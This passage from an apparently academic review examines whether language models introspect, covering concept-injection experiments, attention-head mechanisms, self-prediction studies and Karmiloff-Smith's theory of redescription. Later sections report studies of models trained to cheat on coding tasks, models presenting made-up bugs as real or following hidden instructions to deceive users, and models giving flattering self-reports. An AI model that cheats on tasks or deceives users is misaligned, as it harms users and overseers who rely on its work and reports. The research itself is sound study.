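The same document had the opposite effect on a Llama model with 70 billion weights, lowering its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, where guessing would give 50%. The Qwen model did about as well when the prompt wrongly said that the researchers had changed its weights. Its answers evidently depended on something unusual in the earlier context, but not on what kind of change had caused it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues call this intervention reporting and do not claim that the model monitors its own states in the stronger sense.

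### Separate mechanisms for whether and where

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the yes-or-no question with a choice among eleven answers. The prompt contained ten labelled words. The researchers either injected a concept at one of them or changed nothing, and the model had to give the affected word's label or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not use its own earlier output to find the answer.

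| Model | Correct position with injection | "None" without injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would give 10%. These figures are averages over six ways of labelling the words, for concepts that the models had located best in earlier trials. False alarms were also far more frequent than in Lindsey's experiment. With one set of shuffled labels, the LLaMA model reported a change in 87% of the runs that had none.

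Zou and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers, which they call gate heads, affected whether the model reported a change. One or two router heads in a later layer affected which position it named. When the researchers injected a concept at one word but redirected the router heads' attention to another, the models most often named the word to which attention had been redirected. They also combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position with the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another, and the model usually named the position from the router heads' run. When they restored the gate heads to their normal values, the model tended to answer "none" even though the router heads still supplied a position.

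Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, had earlier found a comparable mechanism for Lindsey's question, mainly in a Gemma model with 27 billion weights. They broke the outputs of its MLPs down into features. Some features in later layers promote the answer "no" by default. An injection activates many features in earlier layers that suppress these "no" features, and which earlier features it activates depends on the concept. Returning the most important "no" features to their normal values during an injection cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. The same change lowered the model's accuracy only from 57.7% to 46.2% when the researchers forced it to name a concept, so naming relies largely on other mechanisms.

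The ability to detect injected thoughts appears only after the later stage of training. Without that stage, the Gemma model reported detecting a thought in 42.3% of runs where none was injected, about as often as in runs where one was. A comparison of successive training stages in another model, OLMo, showed that training on examples of good answers didn't help. Training on pairs of a better and a worse answer reduced false alarms to nearly zero, and the model still detected injected thoughts at a moderate rate.

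Training models to refuse requests may also teach them to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in the Gemma model's activations that produces refusals, detection of injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They conclude that the model had more introspective capacity than it normally showed. A change of criterion, in which the model became more willing to report an injection but no better at detecting one, would explain the gain equally well. The rates after removal correspond to a $d'$ of about 1.8. A model with the same sensitivity that detected 10.8% of injections would raise a false alarm in only about 0.1% of ordinary runs, which is hard to distinguish from zero.

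### Detecting something without knowing what

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models reported that something had happened even when they couldn't reliably name the injected concept. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". They also needed fewer tokens to detect an injection than to guess the right concept.

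These models register an event without its property, which is the reverse of subliminal perception as Dienes and Perner describe it, where a person represents the property "butter" but no event.

An attitude must be towards something, so to represent itself as thinking about bread, a model must represent "bread" and connect it with the thinking. A state that means only "something is unusual" could represent just a simple property of the run, which is the lowest step of the hierarchy. Even a model that correctly names "bread" may have separate, unconnected states for "unusual" and "bread", since its answer would still be right when only one concept is injected.

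Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing the connection. He injected a concept such as "bread" while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to name the word it was thinking about or to copy the sentence. All the models he tested could do both well above chance, so they could keep the injected concept separate from the text. But Lindsey suggests that the two instructions may direct attention to different layers. If so, the model could do both tasks without an internal state that marks one item as thought and the other as read. A stricter test would be to inject one concept, put another in the text, and ask the model whether it thought or read a given word.

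### A general shift towards "yes"

An injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to anything. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) concludes that this entirely explains apparent success on its yes-or-no detection task. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested small open models for it by comparing the change in the logit margin,

$$\Delta = (\ell_{\text{yes}} - \ell_{\text{no}})_{\text{injected}} - (\ell_{\text{yes}} - \ell_{\text{no}})_{\text{normal}}$$

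for the question about injected thoughts and for questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. A shared bias would produce the same change for both, and it accounted for the whole effect.

Lindsey had included a similar control. In Claude Opus 4.1, the injections didn't increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose answer was "no". This doesn't rule out a general bias toward "yes", because he counted answers and didn't compare the margins of "yes" over "no". Suppose the margin is −2 for the question about thoughts and −10 for an obvious falsehood. An injection that adds 3 to both changes them to +1 and −7, so only the first answer becomes "yes".

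Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results partly fit this worry. Injections barely changed responses to questions with obvious answers, but they raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points for questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. For the question about injected thoughts, the probability rose by up to 39.1 points.

Macar and colleagues offer a different argument. They subtracted one concept vector from another and injected the result in both directions. If detection came from a single direction that favours "yes", reversing the vector should favour "no". But for 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model reported an injection in both directions. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, though an injection in either direction could still make the model less likely to answer "no".

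Zou and colleagues' task avoids the problem because a bias towards "yes" doesn't help a model choose the correct position out of ten. The objection invalidates some yes-or-no results in small models, but it can't explain localisation.

### Is noticing an anomaly introspection?

Singh and colleagues accept that a model that detects injections has some access to its own activations, because injections leave no trace in the input. But they doubt that the model represents those activations as its own states. All computation in a language model uses activations, including classifying a film review as positive, which nobody considers introspection. They compare what is missing to reflection in programming, which lets a program obtain descriptions of the values in its memory and act on them, as well as use the values.

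To test what the models' reports depend on, the researchers added a condition with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a certain topic and wanted to relate everything to it. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported an injected thought in this condition too. When the researchers added "manipulation of the text" as a possible answer, the Llama model performed near chance and tended to answer "injection", while the Qwen model mostly answered that nothing had happened.

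So these models can't tell an injection from a strange prompt. They may still represent their own states, just as a person may notice an intrusive thought and be wrong about where it came from. Singh and colleagues make this point, and also note that a model that passed their test might only have learned to recognise some telltale sign of injection. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation becomes unusually long would report many injections correctly without representing anything as a state of the model.

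Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly is a form of introspection if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the injected concept. Their gate heads are evidence for the last condition, because the model can have the position available and still answer "none". But the heads could work as a switch that opens when something looks odd. Such a switch could separate whether there is an anomaly from where it is without representing anything about the model itself, as a fire alarm does with smoke.

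Part of the disagreement is about what counts as introspection. Comsa and Shanahan, in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), require only that a self-report accurately describe an internal state and that the state help cause the report. Many of these results meet that standard. Lindsey thinks it is too weak because it includes a model that learns about itself by reading its own transcript, which anyone else could do. He prefers a proposal by Siyuan Song and colleagues that introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with as little computation. Singh and colleagues also require a representation of the state.

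Only that last requirement concerns the attitude. A report can meet the other two definitions even if the model represents only the property that the report names.

### Does a model know itself better than others do?

Li Ji-An and colleagues gave models sentences labelled according to the models' own activations, and asked them to label new sentences in the same way. They took success as evidence that the models could monitor those activations. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier, using only the input words' vectors before any processing, predicted one set of labels at least as well as the model did, so the original task could be solved from the text. When they based another set of labels on a direction unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always choosing the more common label.

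Felix Binder and colleagues, in *Looking Inward* (2024), trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. These models did better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. This suggests privileged access, but Singh and colleagues point out that a model could work out the answer it would give and then read the requested property off that answer. The model would need to represent the answer, but not itself as the one giving it.

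Lindsey reports that Song and colleagues explain such results by the similarity between models. Models predict other models better the more alike they are, and every model is most like itself. This agrees with Song and colleagues' finding on grammar, where a model's judgements predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model.

A larger test covers behaviour that matters to users, such as giving in to pressure or misusing a tool. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured twelve model configurations on nine evaluations and asked each configuration to predict how often it would show the tested behaviour under different conditions. In one evaluation, the model predicted how often it would abandon a correct answer in each school or university subject when a user objected. The table shows the correlation between predicted and measured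 behaviour, where 1 would be perfect.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Average of what the other models predicted about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |

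The last row has an advantage because averaging many answers removes noise. A fairer comparison is between how well each model's predictions fitted its own behaviour and how well they fitted the other models' behaviour. They fitted its own behaviour better by only 0.02.

This result would mean little if all the models behaved alike, since each would then have little to know about itself in particular. On two evaluations of whether agents break a policy, the models' behaviour differed a great deal. There, models' predictions about themselves did correlate better with their behaviour than their predictions about AI agents in general (0.11 against −0.09, and 0.22 against 0.02). But other models' predictions about themselves correlated with a given model's behaviour about equally well or better (0.24 and 0.21).

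Models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower when asked about "you" than when asked about a generic agent. A state explicitly represents the holder only if its function is to indicate whose behaviour or knowledge is in question. An answer that becomes more flattering when the question is about "you" is poor evidence that a model has such a state.

These studies concern a model's general tendencies, whereas concept injection concerns its current state. A model could be ignorant of its tendencies and still detect its current state, just as a person can misjudge her own character but know that she has a headache.

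### Whose state is it?

To test whether a model represents who holds an attitude, a researcher needs to vary the holder and keep everything else the same. For example, two versions of a conversation about a lost key could both place the key in the drawer, but in one only the user has seen it there and in the other only the model has. A probe for who knows should then also work for new facts and for other attitudes, such as intending. Changing the state the probe finds from "the user knows" to "I know" should make the model tell the user where the key is when it would otherwise have asked.

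A model could pass the test by treating itself as just another character, named "Assistant". The researcher would therefore also have to change the speakers' names and order. If the state represents the model as "I", it should track the part of the conversation that the model produces.

None of these experiments meets that standard. Lindsey leaves open whether models connect internal states with the Assistant rather than with the user or another character in the text. Macar and colleagues provide some evidence that the connection is loose. When they reversed the roles, so that the "user" had to say whether there was an injected thought, their Gemma model still detected some injections, though fewer than usual, and raised no false alarms. The mechanism responds to a disturbance in the model's computation, and whichever character has to answer can report it. In a dialogue between two named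 characters, however, the model made things up.

The result closest to representing the holder comes from an experiment by Lindsey. He gave a model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and wrote the model's reply himself, for instance "bread". Then he asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. If he had injected "bread" while the model read the sentence, it more often said it had meant the word and invented a reason. Injecting "bread" after the reply had no such effect.

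In this experiment, the word could have come from the model or from someone else, and the model's answer about whether it meant the word depends on an earlier internal state. The answer can also be false, as one would expect if that state represented an intention. But Lindsey's own explanation is that the model compares the word with what it had been about to say. It could make the same comparison for any speaker whose next word it had predicted, and answer "she didn't mean that" without having a separate state for its own intentions. Adding a second speaker to the experiment and forcing a word on each speaker in turn would show whether the model has such a state.

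## Whether learning makes a network's knowledge more explicit

Karmiloff-Smith's levels are stages that a single piece of knowledge passes through. In *Précis of Beyond modularity*, she describes redescription as a process that turns information in a mind into knowledge to that mind. Most of the experiments so far tested networks only after training had finished, so they can't show whether redescription occurred. For example, the model in the country swaps may have redescribed knowledge that once served a single procedure, or it may have learned about each country in a widely usable format from the start.

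Evidence of redescription has to come from several points in training. The network would first have to master a task. The same knowledge would then have to appear in a second format that more of the network's computations can use. That second format would have to be derived from the first rather than learned from new training data, and the network would have to retain the original procedure.

### Knowledge in the system

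In *The Cognizer's Innards* (1993), Karmiloff-Smith and the philosopher Andy Clark argued that the neural networks of the time never got past the first step. In their terms, such a network has "knowledge in the system" but not "knowledge to the system". The philosopher Daniel Dennett quotes this contrast in his reply, *Learning and Labeling* (1993). Karmiloff-Smith and Clark reasoned that training spreads everything about a domain across the same weights, which helps the network generalise but makes it practically impossible to use one part of the knowledge without the rest. The knowledge therefore has an effect only when the network performs the task. In their view, a child at this point begins to redescribe what it knows, but a network learns nothing further.

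*Consciousness and metarepresentation* (Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali, 2007) illustrates the argument with a network that Geoffrey Hinton described in 1986. The network learned who was related to whom in an English family and an Italian one. Given "Maria" and "wife", for example, it had to output "Roberto". Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked Maria as Italian, yet the hidden units came to encode nationality. A probe could recover nationality from these units, but the network could use it only to name relatives.

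Dennett warns against exaggerating how closely training ties knowledge to one task. A pianist who has practised only with her hands will probably learn an organ's pedals faster than a beginner. Language models are a bigger problem for the argument, because predicting text involves many different tasks, and the country swaps show that one format can serve several of them. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's claim is therefore too strong for today's networks. But standard training changes the weights to reduce errors, so a network that made no errors would stop changing unless the training also rewarded something else, such as small weights. In Karmiloff-Smith's account, children start to redescribe their knowledge when they stop making errors.

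The replies also disagree about what redescription requires. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith thought that language depends on a deeper ability to redescribe, which some other mammals might share. Dennett suggested that redescription depends on language instead. A child who hears "Hot! Don't touch the stove!" may repeat the words before she understands them. The words become familiar objects in her memory that she can attach to situations and compare, and eventually she makes silent labels of her own. If Dennett is right, language models have had the raw material for redescription from early in training, whereas on Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's view a model could have all the words without the ability to redescribe.

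Abrahamsen (1993), in *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, doubts that children need a new representation. She imagines a girl, Paloma, who had the concept of a leg before she could draw a person fluently. When Paloma later draws a person with a leg missing, she uses this concept to find the right place in her drawing procedure. She has gained a process that coordinates the concept with the procedure, both of which she already had. Such a process should help in every domain at once, but Karmiloff-Smith says that children redescribe one domain at a time. Abrahamsen replies that the ages in Karmiloff-Smith's data are roughly the same across several domains.

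Her alternative also matters for networks, where a representation may gain new uses without changing format because another part of the network has learned to read it. Use across tasks can therefore show that knowledge has become more accessible, but not that redescription caused the change.

### Attempts to build redescription

Clark and Karmiloff-Smith suggested starting with skeletonization, a technique that removes the least relevant units from a trained network. They proposed pruning a copy and keeping the original. This would give the right order of events, in which mastery comes first, a smaller network follows, and the original remains. It is less clear whether the pruned network would be more useful. Abrahamsen had considered copying whole networks to give the copies a head start in a new domain, but couldn't think of two domains where this offered an obvious advantage.

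Brook (1998), in *Cascade-Correlation as a Model of Representational Redescription*, used networks that grow as they learn. A cascade-correlation network starts without hidden units. When its error stops falling, the algorithm adds a hidden unit whose activity tracks the remaining error, then freezes the unit's incoming weights. Each new unit receives the outputs of the earlier ones. The network therefore builds increasingly abstract representations from earlier ones without overwriting them.

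Brook's first model learned to interpret French articles, a task based on Karmiloff-Smith's experiments with children. The role of the articles in its internal representations changed during learning, and the network made errors that Brook regards as symptoms of redescription. A second model learned to count short series of stimuli and compare their sizes. Brook tested whether learning one task helped with another, as it should if the knowledge had become more accessible. There was some transfer, but a further study, with networks that learned formal grammars, suggested that transfer depended on how perceptually similar the stimuli were, as it does in other networks trained on labelled examples.

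The transfer results are stronger evidence against redescription than the errors are for it, because knowledge at E1 should help with a problem that has the same structure even if it looks different. Also, cascade-correlation adds units because the network is still making errors, whereas the children in Karmiloff-Smith's account redescribe their knowledge after they have succeeded.

The psychologist James McClelland heard the same complaint from Karmiloff-Smith in person. In 1987 he presented a network that reproduced how children's judgements about a balance scale develop, and she told him that he had modelled the implicit part and left out the redescription. In *Representational Redescription*, McClelland (2021) answers with work by his former student Andrew Lampinen. In Lampinen's networks, a pattern of activation $z$ determines the weights of another network, which performs the task.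 If $H$ is the network that translates the pattern into weights, and $f$ is the network that plays a game from position $x$, its move is

$$y = f\big(x;\, H(z)\big)$$

Another network, $M$, can then turn $z$ into a new pattern, $z' = M(z)$. Lampinen trained $M$ on some games to convert a strategy for winning into one for losing, and it could then do the same for other games.

In Lampinen's design, another process can change the knowledge behind a procedure, which is much of what Clark and Karmiloff-Smith wanted. But the researcher set up this arrangement, and McClelland acknowledges that the network, unlike a child, doesn't start the process itself. The design also produces the weights from a manipulable pattern, whereas redescription starts with a working procedure and produces a manipulable representation from it.

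### A network that bets on another network

Cleeremans and colleagues used a second network to observe a first. In one experiment, the first network learned to recognise digits, using 20 inputs, 5 hidden units and 10 outputs. The second received the 5 hidden values and had to reproduce all 35 values in the first network. After 50 to 100 passes through the digits, the second network's error had fallen by a larger proportion than the first network's. They conclude that the hidden units contained information that the first network could not yet use. The comparison is not quite fair, because 5 of the 35 values were the second network's own inputs. The second network's new format also appeared before the first network had mastered the digits, and nothing else used that format.

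In another experiment, the second network bet on the first one's answers. This imitates a test in which people place a high or low bet after each decision. Someone who does better than chance but bets no more on her correct answers than on her errors seems to be unaware of her knowledge. The first network recognized digits shaped like those on a digital watch. Its 100 hidden units fed the second network, which had one output for a high bet and one for a low bet. Through training, the second network learned to bet high when the first was right.

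The bets got worse for about the first 40 passes and then improved. This looks like the dip in Karmiloff-Smith's account, but it has a simpler explanation. If the first network is right on a share $p$ of trials, always betting low is correct on $1-p$ of them, and always betting high is correct on $p$. A second network that merely switched from low to high when $p$ passed one half would score

$$\max(p,\, 1-p)$$

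The second network, which bets on whether the first network's answers are right, could do well by always making whichever bet is more often correct. When the first network is right about 10% of the time, always betting low is correct 90% of the time. The accuracy of this strategy falls to 50% when the first network is right half the time, then rises again as always betting high becomes the better choice. Cleeremans and colleagues found that the second network mostly bet low early in training and high later. Its error also rose at first in a version that learned a million times more slowly. The dip in its betting accuracy therefore probably reflects the first network's progress rather than something new the second network learned.

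In *Know thyself*, Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010) compared such networks with GY, a patient with blindsight. They simulated faint stimuli by adding noise. Their results give these shares of high bets:

| | After correct answers | After errors |
|---|---|---|
| GY, faint stimuli | 16% | 23% |
| GY, clear stimuli | 80% | 20% |
| Networks, noisy stimuli | 37% | 9% |
| Networks, clear stimuli | 63% | 23% |

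Pasquali and colleagues report that their networks fit the results from the patient GY well, because both failed to bet to their advantage when stimuli were faint. But GY bet high no more often when he was right than when he was wrong, while the networks still bet high four times as often when they were right. The noise mainly made the networks bet high less often. It hardly changed how well their bets distinguished correct answers from errors ($d'$ was about 1.0 with noise and 1.1 without), so the simulation doesn't reproduce the most striking feature of blindsight.

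In the digit experiment, the second network has the same design as a probe with a hidden layer, and it learns from the same kind of labels as Orgad and colleagues' probe for errors. It differs from a probe because its bet is part of the system's own behaviour, so the system itself contains a component that reads the information. But that component has only one use, which it learned from outside feedback. Two procedures now use the information instead of one, which is a small step towards E1.

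Pasquali and colleagues apply a stricter standard. In one of their simulations, a second network read the first one's hidden units while both learned a card game. They say that the first network's knowledge remained "in" the system without being available "for" it, because the two networks depended on each other and the second did not represent accuracy as such. They give more credit to a design in which the first network had to reproduce its input and the second received the difference between that input and the first network's output. A large difference meant an error. The second network learned to bet on random patterns and then bet on strings from an artificial grammar without further training.

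This ability to transfer is an advantage over an ordinary probe. But the second network gets it by comparing inputs with outputs, without using the hidden units, so an observer who saw only the input and output units could make the same comparison. The bets also concern how reliable an answer is, so they are closer to an explicit attitude in Dienes and Perner's hierarchy than to a new format for knowledge about digits or grammar. Nevertheless, in *Learning to Be Conscious*, Cleeremans, Achoui and colleagues propose redescription as the main way in which monitoring systems learn about the states they monitor.

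Language models can also learn to report something about their own knowledge. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who trained several models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question. Because the models were trained specifically to make these predictions, the result is better described, without further evidence, as a separate verbal skill than as redescription.

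### Describing a habit without lessons in describing it

A better candidate comes from fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples. As *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples that followed a policy without stating it, and the models could then state the policy. One trained on examples of insecure code could say, "The code I write is insecure." No one had taught it to describe its code, so the change from following the policy to stating it seems to have come from within the model.

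Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked for the smallest change that produces this ability. They found that a single rank-1 adapter was enough. Such an adapter leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two vectors, so that an activation $h$ produces

$$(W + b\,a^{\top})\,h = Wh + (a \cdot h)\,b$$

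The addition always lies along the direction $b$, and only its size depends on the input. Bozoukov and colleagues replaced the fine-tuning with one fixed vector added to the activations, which recovered nearly all of the fine-tuning's effect on behaviour. Wang and colleagues (2025) found that models can sometimes still describe themselves when fine-tuning changes only one added vector.

These results make redescription less likely. The original model had probably learned from its training text what insecure code is and the words for it. Fine-tuning may only have strengthened a direction that already represented insecurity and influenced both code and speech. The model would then have acquired the habit through an explicit concept, without first having a procedure it could not describe. Its self-descriptions would still be accurate and depend on an internal state, but the knowledge would never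 have been at Level I.

Bozoukov and colleagues also found that self-description used independent representations for different tasks, which counts against a general ability to inspect whatever fine-tuning has changed. Another useful test would be to ask the models about someone else's code. If a model fine-tuned on insecure code called everyone's code insecure, the added vector would be making the topic more prominent without giving the model any information about itself.

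### Words before deeds

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a base model, trained only to predict text, with the assistant produced by training it further. Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to both. In one message, a user reports taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says that the pain is gone. The assistant's lens readout had "unsafe" and "dangerous" at the top, while the base model's had words such as "pain" and "now". When the dose was 1,000 mg, the assistant's readout included "safe", and the base model's still showed no assessment.

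The base model could give similar answers in these experiments, but the concepts behind them tended to enter its J-space only when it was the assistant's turn to reply. Since the base model could already put such reactions into words, its knowledge was not at Level I. Further training seems to have changed when the model uses that knowledge. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this is because an assistant no longer has to predict the user's next word and can use those token positions to prepare its reply.

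Another comparison followed a model through four stages: ordinary supervised training, reading synthetic documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, learning to cheat through practice, and safety training. The researchers gave each version 40 ordinary coding requests, made its reply begin with "I", and counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" in the lens readout. These words were almost absent at the first stage but common after the documents. Practice made them more common, and safety training reduced them. Karmiloff-Smith's children can do something before they have an idea of how it works, whereas these words became common in the model's readout before it had practised cheating.

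Gurnee and colleagues then changed a model's behaviour by training it on written reflections. They stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through each of ten thousand tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on answers that applied ethical principles to the task. The model had written these answers itself while shown the principles, but the training examples left the principles out. The researchers then tested the model without asking it to reflect, in situations where it might present a made-up software bug as real or follow a hidden instruction to deceive a user. They also removed lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection, such as "honestly", to see whether the improvement depended on them. In the results, higher scores mean more dishonesty.

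| | Original model | After reflection training | Original, words removed | After training, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instruction | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

In the first test, removing the vectors cut the difference between the two models from 0.18 to 0.03, so the improvement depended almost entirely on what the vectors represent. In the second test, removing them also made the original model more dishonest, and the difference fell only from 0.33 to 0.25. Most of the improvement in the second test must have another source, as Gurnee and colleagues partly acknowledge.

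The training made some knowledge more widely available, since what the model had learned to state in one setting affected its actions in another. But this is the reverse of redescription, because the verbal lessons came first and the changes in behaviour followed. The results fit Dennett's suggestion that words can reorganise what a system does, although he was describing how children learn to use their own concepts.

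### Telling redescription from a new skill

To show redescription, researchers would have to change the old representation before the new one appears. Suppose they fine-tune a model on a habit and save it when it has mastered the habit but can't yet describe it. In one copy, they alter the weights that carry the habit so that the model does the opposite. They then train both copies to describe other habits and ask them about this one. If the altered copy describes its altered habit, the description comes from the representation that drives its behaviour. If it describes the original habit, the model learned the description separately. Testing a third model that never learned the habit would show how often a model guesses the right description.

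The next step would be to alter the habit again in a copy that can already describe it. In Karmiloff-Smith's account the old and new formats coexist, so the behaviour could change while the description stayed the same, at least for a while. If both changed at once, a single representation would probably be producing both. Bozoukov and colleagues' results suggest that both would change at once in their models.

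Saving the model at many points would also let researchers look for the dip in performance. Brook's networks made errors of roughly the right kind, but they were still learning from their mistakes. Gurnee and colleagues compared scores before and after reflection training, a comparison that can't reveal a temporary fall in between.

A fall in performance would not be enough by itself, because fine-tuning can damage abilities unrelated to the new knowledge. The errors would have to follow from a new generalisation, as they did when French children began to say *une de voiture*. For example, a model might first learn to leave flaws only in code that handles passwords. If it then began to represent itself as a writer of insecure code, it should start leaving flaws in other code too, although none of its training examples did this. Later it should return to leaving flaws only in password code,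 while still being able to describe that pattern.
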